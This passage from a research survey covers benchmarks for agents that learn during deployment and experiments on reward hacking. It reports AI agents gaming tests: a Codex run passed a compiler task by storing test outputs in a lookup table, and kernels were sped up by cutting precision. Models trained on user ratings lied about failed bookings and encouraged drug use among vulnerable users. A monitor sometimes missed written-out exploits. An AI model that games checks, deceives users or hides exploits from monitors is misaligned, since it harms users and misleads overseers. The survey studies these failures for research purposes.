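| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes Agent | 21.8% | 27.3% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4 |

The median improvement across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. This is not a gain in the sense defined above, because the agents kept their notes in both trials. Even a frozen agent could do better with a hint and a second attempt. As the paper acknowledges, measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a comparison in which the harness is reset before each task.

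The improvement was proportionally larger at higher levels. The median agent's pass rate rose by 22.5% of its original value at level two and by 75% at level five. This pattern could occur even if no lessons carried over, because an agent has to pass all five levels in a row to pass level five, so a small advantage at each level compounds. If feedback and a revision made an agent 12% likelier to pass each level, its pass rate would rise by 25% at level two and 76% at level five.

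The drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw also shows how noisy the comparison is. A second attempt can't directly make an agent lose a level, so either chance or misleading notes must have lowered its score.

#### The examiner is an agent too

A language-model agent grades the exam by opening the submitted files, inspecting the simulated applications and checking both against each criterion. In a sample of 60 submissions, it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of criteria. But a level has about 27 criteria, so if errors were independent and equally common on all of them, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time (0.969²⁷). Errors probably cluster in certain submissions, which would make the true figure higher.

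The grader is also consistent. When it graded the same 556 criteria three times, it gave 99.5% of them the same label every time. Its disagreements with people are therefore mostly repeatable, and an agent could learn to satisfy the grader rather than people in those cases.

### Problems with something to discover

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the problems within each sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can learn only from experience. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the database's quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the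 agent has learned becomes false.

The other five domains are software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, sales forecasting and poker. Asawa and colleagues argue that a sequence of tasks taken from ordinary benchmarks can't serve as such a test. Those tasks are meant to be independent, so a strong enough model could do well on them without learning along the way.

They ran each system five times on each sequence, with and without memory:

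| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code's own history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole conversation history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole conversation history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
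| ACE (playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Keeping the whole conversation worked at least as well as systems designed to manage memory. The playbook method ACE, which also did badly in Tu and colleagues' comparison, was the most expensive. Opus 4.7 gained less than the less powerful Sonnet 4.6, so a more powerful model doesn't necessarily learn better. These models are from spring 2026 or earlier. In July, two systems that keep the whole history, using Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still led the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, followed by Claude Code.

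Asawa and colleagues also separate the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older knowledge can help, from the gain on the problems that follow, when the agent can also learn from the new environment. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain on that first problem but adapted less well afterwards. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no gain on the first problem, so their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

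*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier experience improves an agent's later results on coding, research and language reasoning tasks. It compares compositional streams, in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows, with naive streams, in which such reuse is not guaranteed. Differences between memory designs were clear in the compositional streams but hardly visible in the naive ones. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents perform worse.

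The best scores on held-out coding tasks were 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one. These are raw accuracies, so they don't show how much of either score came from memory. The small difference suggests that practice on well-connected tasks gave little extra help with unfamiliar ones.

### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests retention and transfer separately, and scores note-taking and weight training on the same scale. Its tasks are visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, with gaps between visits. Each visit uses a new grid with the same rule, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an earlier answer.

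The agent can pay one point to see an example of the rule. A wrong answer also costs one point. An unsolved puzzle costs the full 16 points, however little help the agent asked for. The score is therefore the amount of feedback the agent needs, and the benchmark's measure of learning during the stream is

share learned = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory) / (cost with memory wiped − cost with perfect memory).

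An agent with perfect memory loses as many points on its first visit to a puzzle as an agent with no memory, but none on later visits. Suppose an agent loses 4 points on every visit when its memory is wiped each time, or 32 over eight visits. With perfect memory, it would lose 4 in total. If an agent that keeps its memory loses 4 points on the first visit and 2 on each of the other seven, its total loss is 18, and it has learned (32 − 18)/(32 − 4), or half, of what it could.

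After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and test it on new versions of the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They compare its cost on each test with that of a memory-wiped copy:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: saved on familiar puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B: saved on new puzzles | GLM-5.3 Flash: saved on familiar puzzles | GLM-5.3 Flash: saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
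| Harness as shipped | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Harness with expert instructions | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Replaying stored examples | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Storing one program per puzzle | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% | – | – |

Both agents did worse with their harness's own memory than with a simple program that showed them old examples again. GLM often didn't receive the rules it had stored, because of the retrieval failure described in the section on memory. The expert instructions were to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. They helped GLM greatly but made little difference to the smaller Qwen. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model tested, showed no measurable savings in three harnesses as shipped, but saved 62 to 72% on familiar puzzles when given the expert instructions.

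Only weight training produced a measurable saving on new puzzles. During the stream, GLM supplied better replies for situations that Qwen had reached itself, and Qwen was trained to imitate those replies. The saving on new puzzles rose from 29% to 40% when Qwen learned from two users with different puzzles, but it did not rise further with four users.

Some of this transfer came from Qwen learning to use the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness but 31 in a simple loop without it. After training it solved 47 to 52, more than either, which suggests that it also learned something about solving the puzzles. But Qwen had a stronger model as a teacher, and an agent working in a shop may not have one. Lenton and colleagues tried to train the weights without a teacher but did not succeed.

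### Ordinary tasks without resets

Many deployed agents work through unrelated tasks without a reset, and benchmarks built around learnable patterns can't show how this affects them. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running existing tasks without resets. Agents handled up to 20 requests on a simulated smartphone (from the benchmark GAIA2) or up to 40 software issues (from SWE-Bench Pro) in one session. The tasks and graders were the same as in the usual version, so each result could be compared directly with the result from that version.

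Average success stayed within 1.7 points of the result with resets for Claude Opus 4.6 and within 0.3 points for GPT-5.4, but fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Reliability fell more widely. Froger and colleagues ran every sequence several times from a clean start and measured the share of tasks an agent passed in every run, which fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it passed in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

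An average can hide such a change. Suppose an agent with resets always passes one task and always fails another. Its average is 50%, and it passes half of its tasks in all three runs. If it instead passes each task half the time, its average is still 50%, but it passes only 12.5% of tasks in all three runs.

The agents also wrote 20 to 60% less text and reused scripts from earlier tasks. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the limit carried over to later tasks. Runs with fixed-limit scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues didn't assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks or weaker models could explain some of the difference.

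All three models did worse on the software issues with a context window of a million tokens than with a smaller window and regular summaries. The larger window let a session keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history.

#### Training without resets

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, in long sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and has the model complete six more tasks. The reward for each task is 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks that follow, so an action that harms later tasks receives a lower reward.

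All the training tasks resembled the smartphone requests, but the training also helped with software issues:

| Training | Issues solved with resets | Issues solved in one long session | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks from a fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Six tasks from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
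| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Training on six tasks in a row added little further accuracy, but the model then wrote 21 to 41% less text than after single-task training with a long history. After Seq-RL, it also averaged 2.7 rounds of tests per issue in long sessions, up from about 1.1.

Seq-RL trained the model to work with accumulated history before release, and the model's weights stayed fixed afterward. It still solved fewer issues in a long session than with resets, so the history hurt its performance overall.

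### What counts as learning

Two other benchmarks use simpler comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 subtasks and compares an agent that works through them in order with one that does each separately. Working in order generally helped, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and domain. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that combines what it learned from them. The benchmark compares performance on the harder task with and without the basic tasks first.

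The comparisons show how differently researchers define learning:

| Benchmark | What counts as learning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Passing more levels after feedback and a revision | One submission without feedback |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Doing better on problems with a shared hidden structure | The same system without memory |
| *AGENTCL* | Reusing earlier work in later tasks | Streams with and without planned reuse |
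| *Continual-ARC* | Needing less feedback on familiar and new puzzles | The same learner with its memory wiped |
| *ContinualSkillBench* | Scoring higher when subtasks come in sequence | The same subtasks done separately |
| *EmbodiedCLBench* | Solving a harder task after related practice | The same task without practice |

An agent could do well by one definition of improvement and poorly by another. For example, the agents in the banking experiment improved almost only on tasks they had already seen, so they would do well on a retention test but poorly on *EmbodiedCLBench*, where the final task is always new. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses sequences of machine-learning research projects and measures both the final result and how earlier work changes where an agent starts and which ideas it explores.

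Researchers also disagree about which tasks to use. Asawa and colleagues exclude independent tasks because an agent can learn little from one task that would help with the next. Froger and colleagues include them because agents also meet such tasks in real sessions. This difference may explain why keeping the full history helped in one benchmark and hurt in the other. A long record is useful if it shows how a database works, but it may distract an agent whose next task has little to do with the last.

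Despite these differences, several results agree. The memory in current harnesses often brings small gains, and explicit instructions about what to save can matter more than the memory system itself. Notes help most in situations much like earlier ones, and they helped little with unfamiliar tasks in *Continual-ARC* and *AGENTCL*. Both *AGENTCL* and *No Reset* found cases where accumulated experience made agents worse.

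Comparing an agent with a memory-wiped copy of itself can't show whether a gain came from better work. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the official fixes readable in the software's hidden history. The agents learned how to look them up during the early tasks, and their success rate reached 100% by the third. This never happened with memory resets, because each reset deleted the discovery. A comparison with a memory-wiped copy would therefore have shown an enormous gain from looking up the answers.

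## Experiments in which the score rises and real success does not

The agents that looked up the official fixes had a perfect success rate, so the rate gave no sign of a problem. A second score could have revealed the problem if looking up answers did not raise that score too. Several groups have built experiments around this idea, in which the agent tries to raise a score it can see while the researchers use a hidden measure to estimate true success.

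The design is older than language-model agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small neural networks in four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, diabetes care and a video game. They wrote nine flawed scores for these simulations and compared each with the result the designer wanted. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journey times but the score was average speed, which is the flaw described in the section on theory. The smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. The larger ones blocked the slip road, which raised average speed but also raised the average journey time.

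For five of the nine scores, true success fell as the learners became more capable. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the learners switched strategies. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

### Programs that pass their tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to coding agents in May. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. A reference program passes both sets, so they don't contradict each other.

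The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of hidden tests. Here are four programs and their gaps:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Δ in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a separate routine for each command | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
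| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built outside the benchmark | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The database had separate working routines to join two tables, group rows and filter groups. But the routines did not share information about columns, so a query that grouped the rows of a joined table failed.

The second program was an outright cheat. It was supposed to be a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the stored output.

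Nearly every agent reached an almost perfect visible score, whichever model it used. Hidden scores varied widely, and the gap between the visible and hidden scores was larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it poorly predicts the gap on any single task.

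Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. Sparser testing could also contribute, since the short tasks have one visible test for about every 100 lines of reference code and the long tasks have one for about every 840. An experiment that gave long tasks proportionally more tests could separate the two explanations.

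#### More search

Each agent worked inside a search procedure that decided which version of the program to develop next. The simplest procedure improved one program step by step. Autoresearch did the same but kept the version with the highest visible score, and AIDE explored several branches and extended the most promising one. AIDE comes from Weco AI, where Zhao and colleagues work.

For Codex and for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in the later steps of the search, and the worst gaps often grew as well. None of the three search procedures consistently produced a smaller gap than the others. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points with each of them. Codex had its largest average gap with Autoresearch, and the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

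The gap between the visible and hidden scores can grow even as a program improves. If a compiler goes from 53% to 90% on the visible tests and from 43% to 60% on the hidden ones, it is a better compiler, but the gap has grown from 10 to 30 points. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates quality, and only the hidden score shows whether further optimisation made the program worse.

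In the run with the lookup table, AIDE had already found a genuine compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 43% of the hidden tests. It then chose the lookup table, which passed none of them, because the lookup table had a higher visible score.

#### Cheating or inability

An agent can also have a large gap because it can't do the harder task. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding visible tests that combined features, up to about the difficulty of the hidden ones. If an agent had the skill but no reason to use it, these tests should have closed the gap. The gap did narrow on the database task, from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The agents probably found the combinations too difficult on those tasks.

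Zhao and colleagues also sorted the programs by type of failure. Unhandled special cases and features that worked only in isolation were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare.

Claude's C Compiler shows that a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without anyone optimising the visible score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests, and nobody tuned it to the benchmark. Almost all of its 14.5-point gap came from faulty programs that it compiled but should have rejected. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that a compiler rejects faulty programs, while the visible tests cover only working features. A compiler that handled every correct program but never rejected a faulty one would therefore have a gap of about 20 points. The comparison also favours Claude's compiler, because about half of the hidden tests came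 from the suite used to develop it.

The cause of the gap between the visible score and real success matters mainly to the developer who has to close it, since the score is misleading to the customer whatever the cause. Better tests can stop an agent from exploiting weak ones, but they won't enable it to write a database that is beyond its ability.

### Kernels that are fast only on their own

The same four researchers had measured the problem on smaller programs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study reprinted with *SpecBench*. An agent rewrote code up to 100 times, ran it after each change, and built on the versions that scored well. The code improved while the agent's weights stayed fixed.

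On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole neural network trained using it. On 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden measure used the full set.

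An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By this rule, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were hacks. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100 steps.

Some of the visible gains came from exploits. An agent can make a kernel faster by fitting it to one input size, lowering the numerical precision of the whole program, or switching off the calculations that training needs. On ALE-Bench, the agents overfitted to the few cases they could see, an example of the selection of lucky changes described in the theory section.

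The rule probably also counts some honest improvements as hacks. If a kernel accounts for 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%. If the measured times vary with a standard deviation of 1%, about 31% of such improvements will appear to bring no gain or a loss. The rise between 10 and 100 steps is also partly a result of how hacks are counted, because an attempt can't count as a hack until it shows a visible gain.

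Zhao and colleagues tried a cheap remedy. From time to time, the model reviewed the history of its changes and judged whether it had been exploiting the test. The results were erratic:

| When the model reviewed its work | Hacks on KernelBench | Hacks on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
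| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score helped most on KernelBench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why reviews after 15% of steps should help when reviews after 10% or 20% do not. The reviews did not change how the score was calculated, so an exploit that the model failed to recognise still raised the score as much as before.

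### Choosing agents by a hidden score

In a later study from the same company, reward hacking declined as an agent improved. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let a program called AIDE² rewrite the harness of a research agent, an agent that improves code through repeated experiments. Each round had four steps:

1. A second agent proposes a change to the research agent's code.
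2. The changed research agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget. It sees only a visible score for each task.
3. The research agent hands in one solution per task, and AIDE² scores these on hidden data.
4. If the average hidden score beats the best so far, the change stays and the next round builds on it.

Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and kept seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Because AIDE² now used the hidden score to choose which changes to keep, that score could no longer serve as an independent check. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, and the final agent beat the original on all of them.

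They then measured reward hacking on kernels, which had played no part in the selection:

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Hacks among 38 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 rounds | 39% | 15 |
| Final, after 85 rounds | 32% | 12 |
| Built by engineers | 39% | 15 |

The case numbers are calculated from the percentages. The sample is small, and the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only three cases, which could easily be chance. The drop from 21 to 12 is harder to dismiss as chance, although several cases share a kernel and so are not independent.

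These rates can't be compared directly with the 73.8% in the earlier study. A kernel now counted as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster on its own and then either crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The agents had only 20 steps instead of 100. Each rate also covers all 38 cases, so an agent that found fewer visible speedups would have a lower rate without being any less prone to hacking.

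Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which changes caused the decline. One plausible cause is the wording of the final agent's prompts, which include a warning that hidden data will decide the score and a recommendation to choose robust solutions. Another is the new search procedure, which continues to develop several approaches, whereas the original put nearly all its effort into the version with the highest visible score. The researchers can rule out a third candidate, a penalty meant to exclude lucky high scores, because it never changed which solution the agent handed in when they replayed it on past runs.

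The paper describes the decline in hacking as something AIDE² had not been optimising for. That is true of kernels, but every round favoured research agents whose visible gains carried over to hidden data, so a lower rate of hacking is roughly what one would expect. The rejected changes support this reading. About a quarter of those graded had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so AIDE² could have kept them if it had selected on that score.

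### Users who are easy to please

A customer-service agent is usually judged by its customers rather than by hidden tests, and some customers will approve of bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the best and worst conversations became training data for the next round's model. They used other model judges and direct checks of the simulation to measure whether the behaviour was harmful.

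In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the model badly when it admitted the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users described a temptation such as drug use, and rated the model well when it encouraged them to give in. The starting model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, had been trained to refuse such encouragement, but a few rounds of training were enough to undo this. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights changed in the same way.

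At first, all the users in the drug-use scenario rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then reduced this group to 2% of users, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' drug use and gave everyone else sensible advice. When two requests differed only in how they described the user's character, the model gave opposite answers.

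Such a change would hardly show in the average rating. Suppose the vulnerable users give a thumbs-up 20% of the time to honest advice and 90% of the time to encouragement. If they make up 2% of all users, encouraging them raises the overall share of positive ratings by only 1.4 percentage points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change either. With 2% vulnerable users, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

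Two attempts at prevention had mixed results:

- *Safety examples.* Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The model remained almost as harmful in the drug-use scenario but did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- *A filter.* A second model removed harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter found harder to recognise.

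The experiment shows what training can do if some users give such ratings, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users easy to win over, and the models they used are now far behind the best. Williams and colleagues point out that testing this on real people would raise ethical problems.

### When the exploit is in writing

The trained Llama model's policy of targeting vulnerable users was stored in its weights, where no one could read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) examines what happens when an agent learns such a policy as text. It compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, the method described earlier that rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well, using Qwen3-30B-A3B for both.

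They designed three tasks with a flaw in each score:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded that answer.
- In a scenario based on the work by Williams and colleagues, users asked about delusional ideas, for instance that streetlights were spying on them. The score rewarded agreement with users who trusted AI and honest answers to users who were sceptical of it.
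- In a word game, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism too, so the model scored better if it kept quiet about any flaws.

All the best-scoring prompts taught the model to exploit these flaws. The first row is for one of the six kinds of hint, an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

| Task | Proxy score | True success | Share of chances to cheat that the model took |
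|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with hints | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word game | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

In the quiz, half the questions had hints. The model followed about 98% of the hints and answered about 80% of the other questions correctly, so its proxy score was 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.89. Only the unhinted half contributed to true success, which was therefore about 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40.

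People could read each of these strategies in the prompt. The quiz prompt included an instruction to copy any answer found in the metadata. The prompt for delusional ideas had separate instructions for "The Believer" and "The Skeptic". The word game prompt included instructions to call every link valid and never express doubt.

A monitoring model compared the two kinds of learning by checking whether the exploit was clearly described in the prompt, or in the reasoning that the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote before answering. Among models that cheated often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning did in all three tasks. The difference was largest in the word game, where the reasoning hardly ever mentioned the exploit. The comparison is less certain for delusional ideas, because the result may depend on the strength of the monitor. In models that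 cheated at least 80% of the time, it found the exploit in 45% of the reasoning samples, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stronger monitor would have found it in about 75%.

Part of the prompts' advantage could come from the instructions GEPA received. In three of the four versions of the experiment, Biddulph and Carroll asked the model that writes the prompts to look for exploits, which makes it likely to describe them. Without this request, GEPA still produced clear descriptions in the quiz, but it seldom found the exploit in the other two tasks, so they provide little evidence. In the word game, only one run without the request cheated often. It described the exploit in 32% of cases, compared with 93% when GEPA was asked to look for exploits and 1% for reinforcement learning.

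#### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll had a model remove only the offending lines from the prompts. True success rose in all three tasks and the proxy score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the repair had made performance worse. In the word game, average true success rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and the cheating rate fell from 47% to 25%.

In the word game, the editing model needed instructions that described the specific exploit. When its instructions mentioned only exploits in general, the rate fell no lower than 43%, because the editor did not flag text that told a model to leave out criticism. In the other two tasks, the general instruction worked about as well as the specific one.

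Some of the influence can also remain after the edit. One prompt still told the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt need not mention a fault that the model already has, because the model can produce it without instruction.

The comparison favours prompts because these exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to have no such advantage with complicated exploits in code, which a model has to work out in its reasoning. Prompts also have limited capacity, and in two of the three tasks no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model.

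GEPA and reinforcement learning can work together. Given answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, GEPA wrote prompts that imitated them, which significantly raised the score in the word game. Developers could use such a prompt as a readable summary of what the model learned in training, though it would cover only the habits that the prompt reproduces.

### Do more capable agents exploit scores more?

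Pan and colleagues concluded that more capable learners often exploit flawed scores more, but in *SpecBench* the stronger models had smaller gaps. In the kernel study, the models' ranking depended on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often on KernelBench (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex least often (70.5%), while on ALE-Bench GPT-5.1-Codex hacked most often (55.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 least often (33.3%).

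One difference is whether honest work can earn the top score. In *SpecBench* it can, because a program that follows the specification passes every visible test. A model good enough to write that program has no need to cheat. In the traffic simulation, a car that merges properly always scores lower than one that blocks the slip road, so a better learner is more likely to discover blocking, and the score rewards it for continuing. Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In a version of the video game that rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, larger networks mostly flew better, and both the flawed score and the true one went up.

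The two groups of researchers also used "more capable" to mean different things. Pan and colleagues varied the size of a network, its training time, the precision of its controls and the quality of its information. They treated all four as ways to give a learner more power to optimise a flawed score, although more precise controls and better information lowered true success without clearly raising that score. Zhao and colleagues compared finished language models by their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model with more knowledge may write better code and better understand what the specification is for. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave the same agent more search steps, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues varied, the gap remained or grew.

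*SpecBench*'s measure of hacking also favours strong models. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is close to 100% minus the hidden score. Stronger models' smaller gaps therefore mostly reflect that they pass more hidden tests, which one would expect even if every model were equally prone to cheating. Cheating can also require skill, and the lookup-table compiler came from an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the stronger models in the study.

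A model's willingness to use exploits depends on its training as well as its ability. Biddulph and Carroll's prompt-writing models were among the best available, yet they seemed reluctant to suggest exploits until asked, probably because of their safety training. But further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% on a benchmark by Thaman, cited by Zhao and colleagues. AIDE² did not change the model's weights and selected harnesses by their hidden scores, so the decline it produced reflects that selection more than any general effect of capability.

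An experiment could separate these explanations by giving weak and strong language models the same amount of search on two versions of each task. Honest work would earn the top visible score in the first version, while an exploit would earn more in the second. If the account above is right, stronger models would have smaller gaps than weaker ones in the first version and larger gaps in the second, unless their training had made them unwilling to use the exploit.

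## Whether a test before release still holds after the agent has learned

Before release, developers usually test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, protects private data and stays within its permissions. The results apply to the version tested, with weights θ₀ and persistent state s₀. If the agent keeps learning, a customer who arrives after n updates uses a version with θₙ and sₙ, which may be untested.

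Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that if models adapt to each user, there will be at least as many models as users. If a supplier's agent learned separately in each of 1,000 shops and was updated weekly in each shop, it would go through 52,000 versions in a year.

Later versions could also be safer than the first. The old test becomes misleading only if ordinary learning can undo the behaviour that the test checked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen without any attack. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, so giving in usually pleases them. An agent that learns from user satisfaction will therefore refuse less and less, even when a request is harmful. The essay covers changes to the weights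 but not memory features, because people can delete a harmful document from memory. In several of the experiments below, however, agents became less safe through memory alone.

### What a test of answers can't reveal

Developers might hope to find out in advance which agents will stay safe by testing the first version more thoroughly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee this when learning changes the weights. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Let O be a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a request x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model f with weights θ passes the test if

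f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

One training step of size α on a set of data V changes the weights to

θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where L measures the model's error on V. Bakman and colleagues call a model robust to V if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, whatever the value of α.

They prove that, under mild technical conditions and for any non-empty O and V, a model can pass the test without being robust, and no black-box test can establish that a model is robust, even with unlimited queries. This holds even if V contains only harmless data unrelated to the forbidden answers.

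Two versions of a model can give identical outputs before release and different outputs after the same training. Consider a model with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x. One version has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose each is then trained for one step of size 0.1 on a single example in which the input 1 should give 1.1, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the first version's weights both become 1.01, while the second version's become 10.001 and 0.2. For the input 1, the first version now returns 1.02 and the second returns 2.00.

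The proof does the same with matrices, replacing two layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. This leaves every output unchanged but changes the effect of training. With enough hidden units, some choice of A makes the next training step produce a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden weights.

So a fragile model can look exactly like a safe one, but this says nothing about how often ordinary training produces a fragile model. To get one, Bakman and colleagues had to train for it. They rewarded good behaviour under the current weights and bad behaviour after one step on 32 harmless examples from a set of general instructions. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights:

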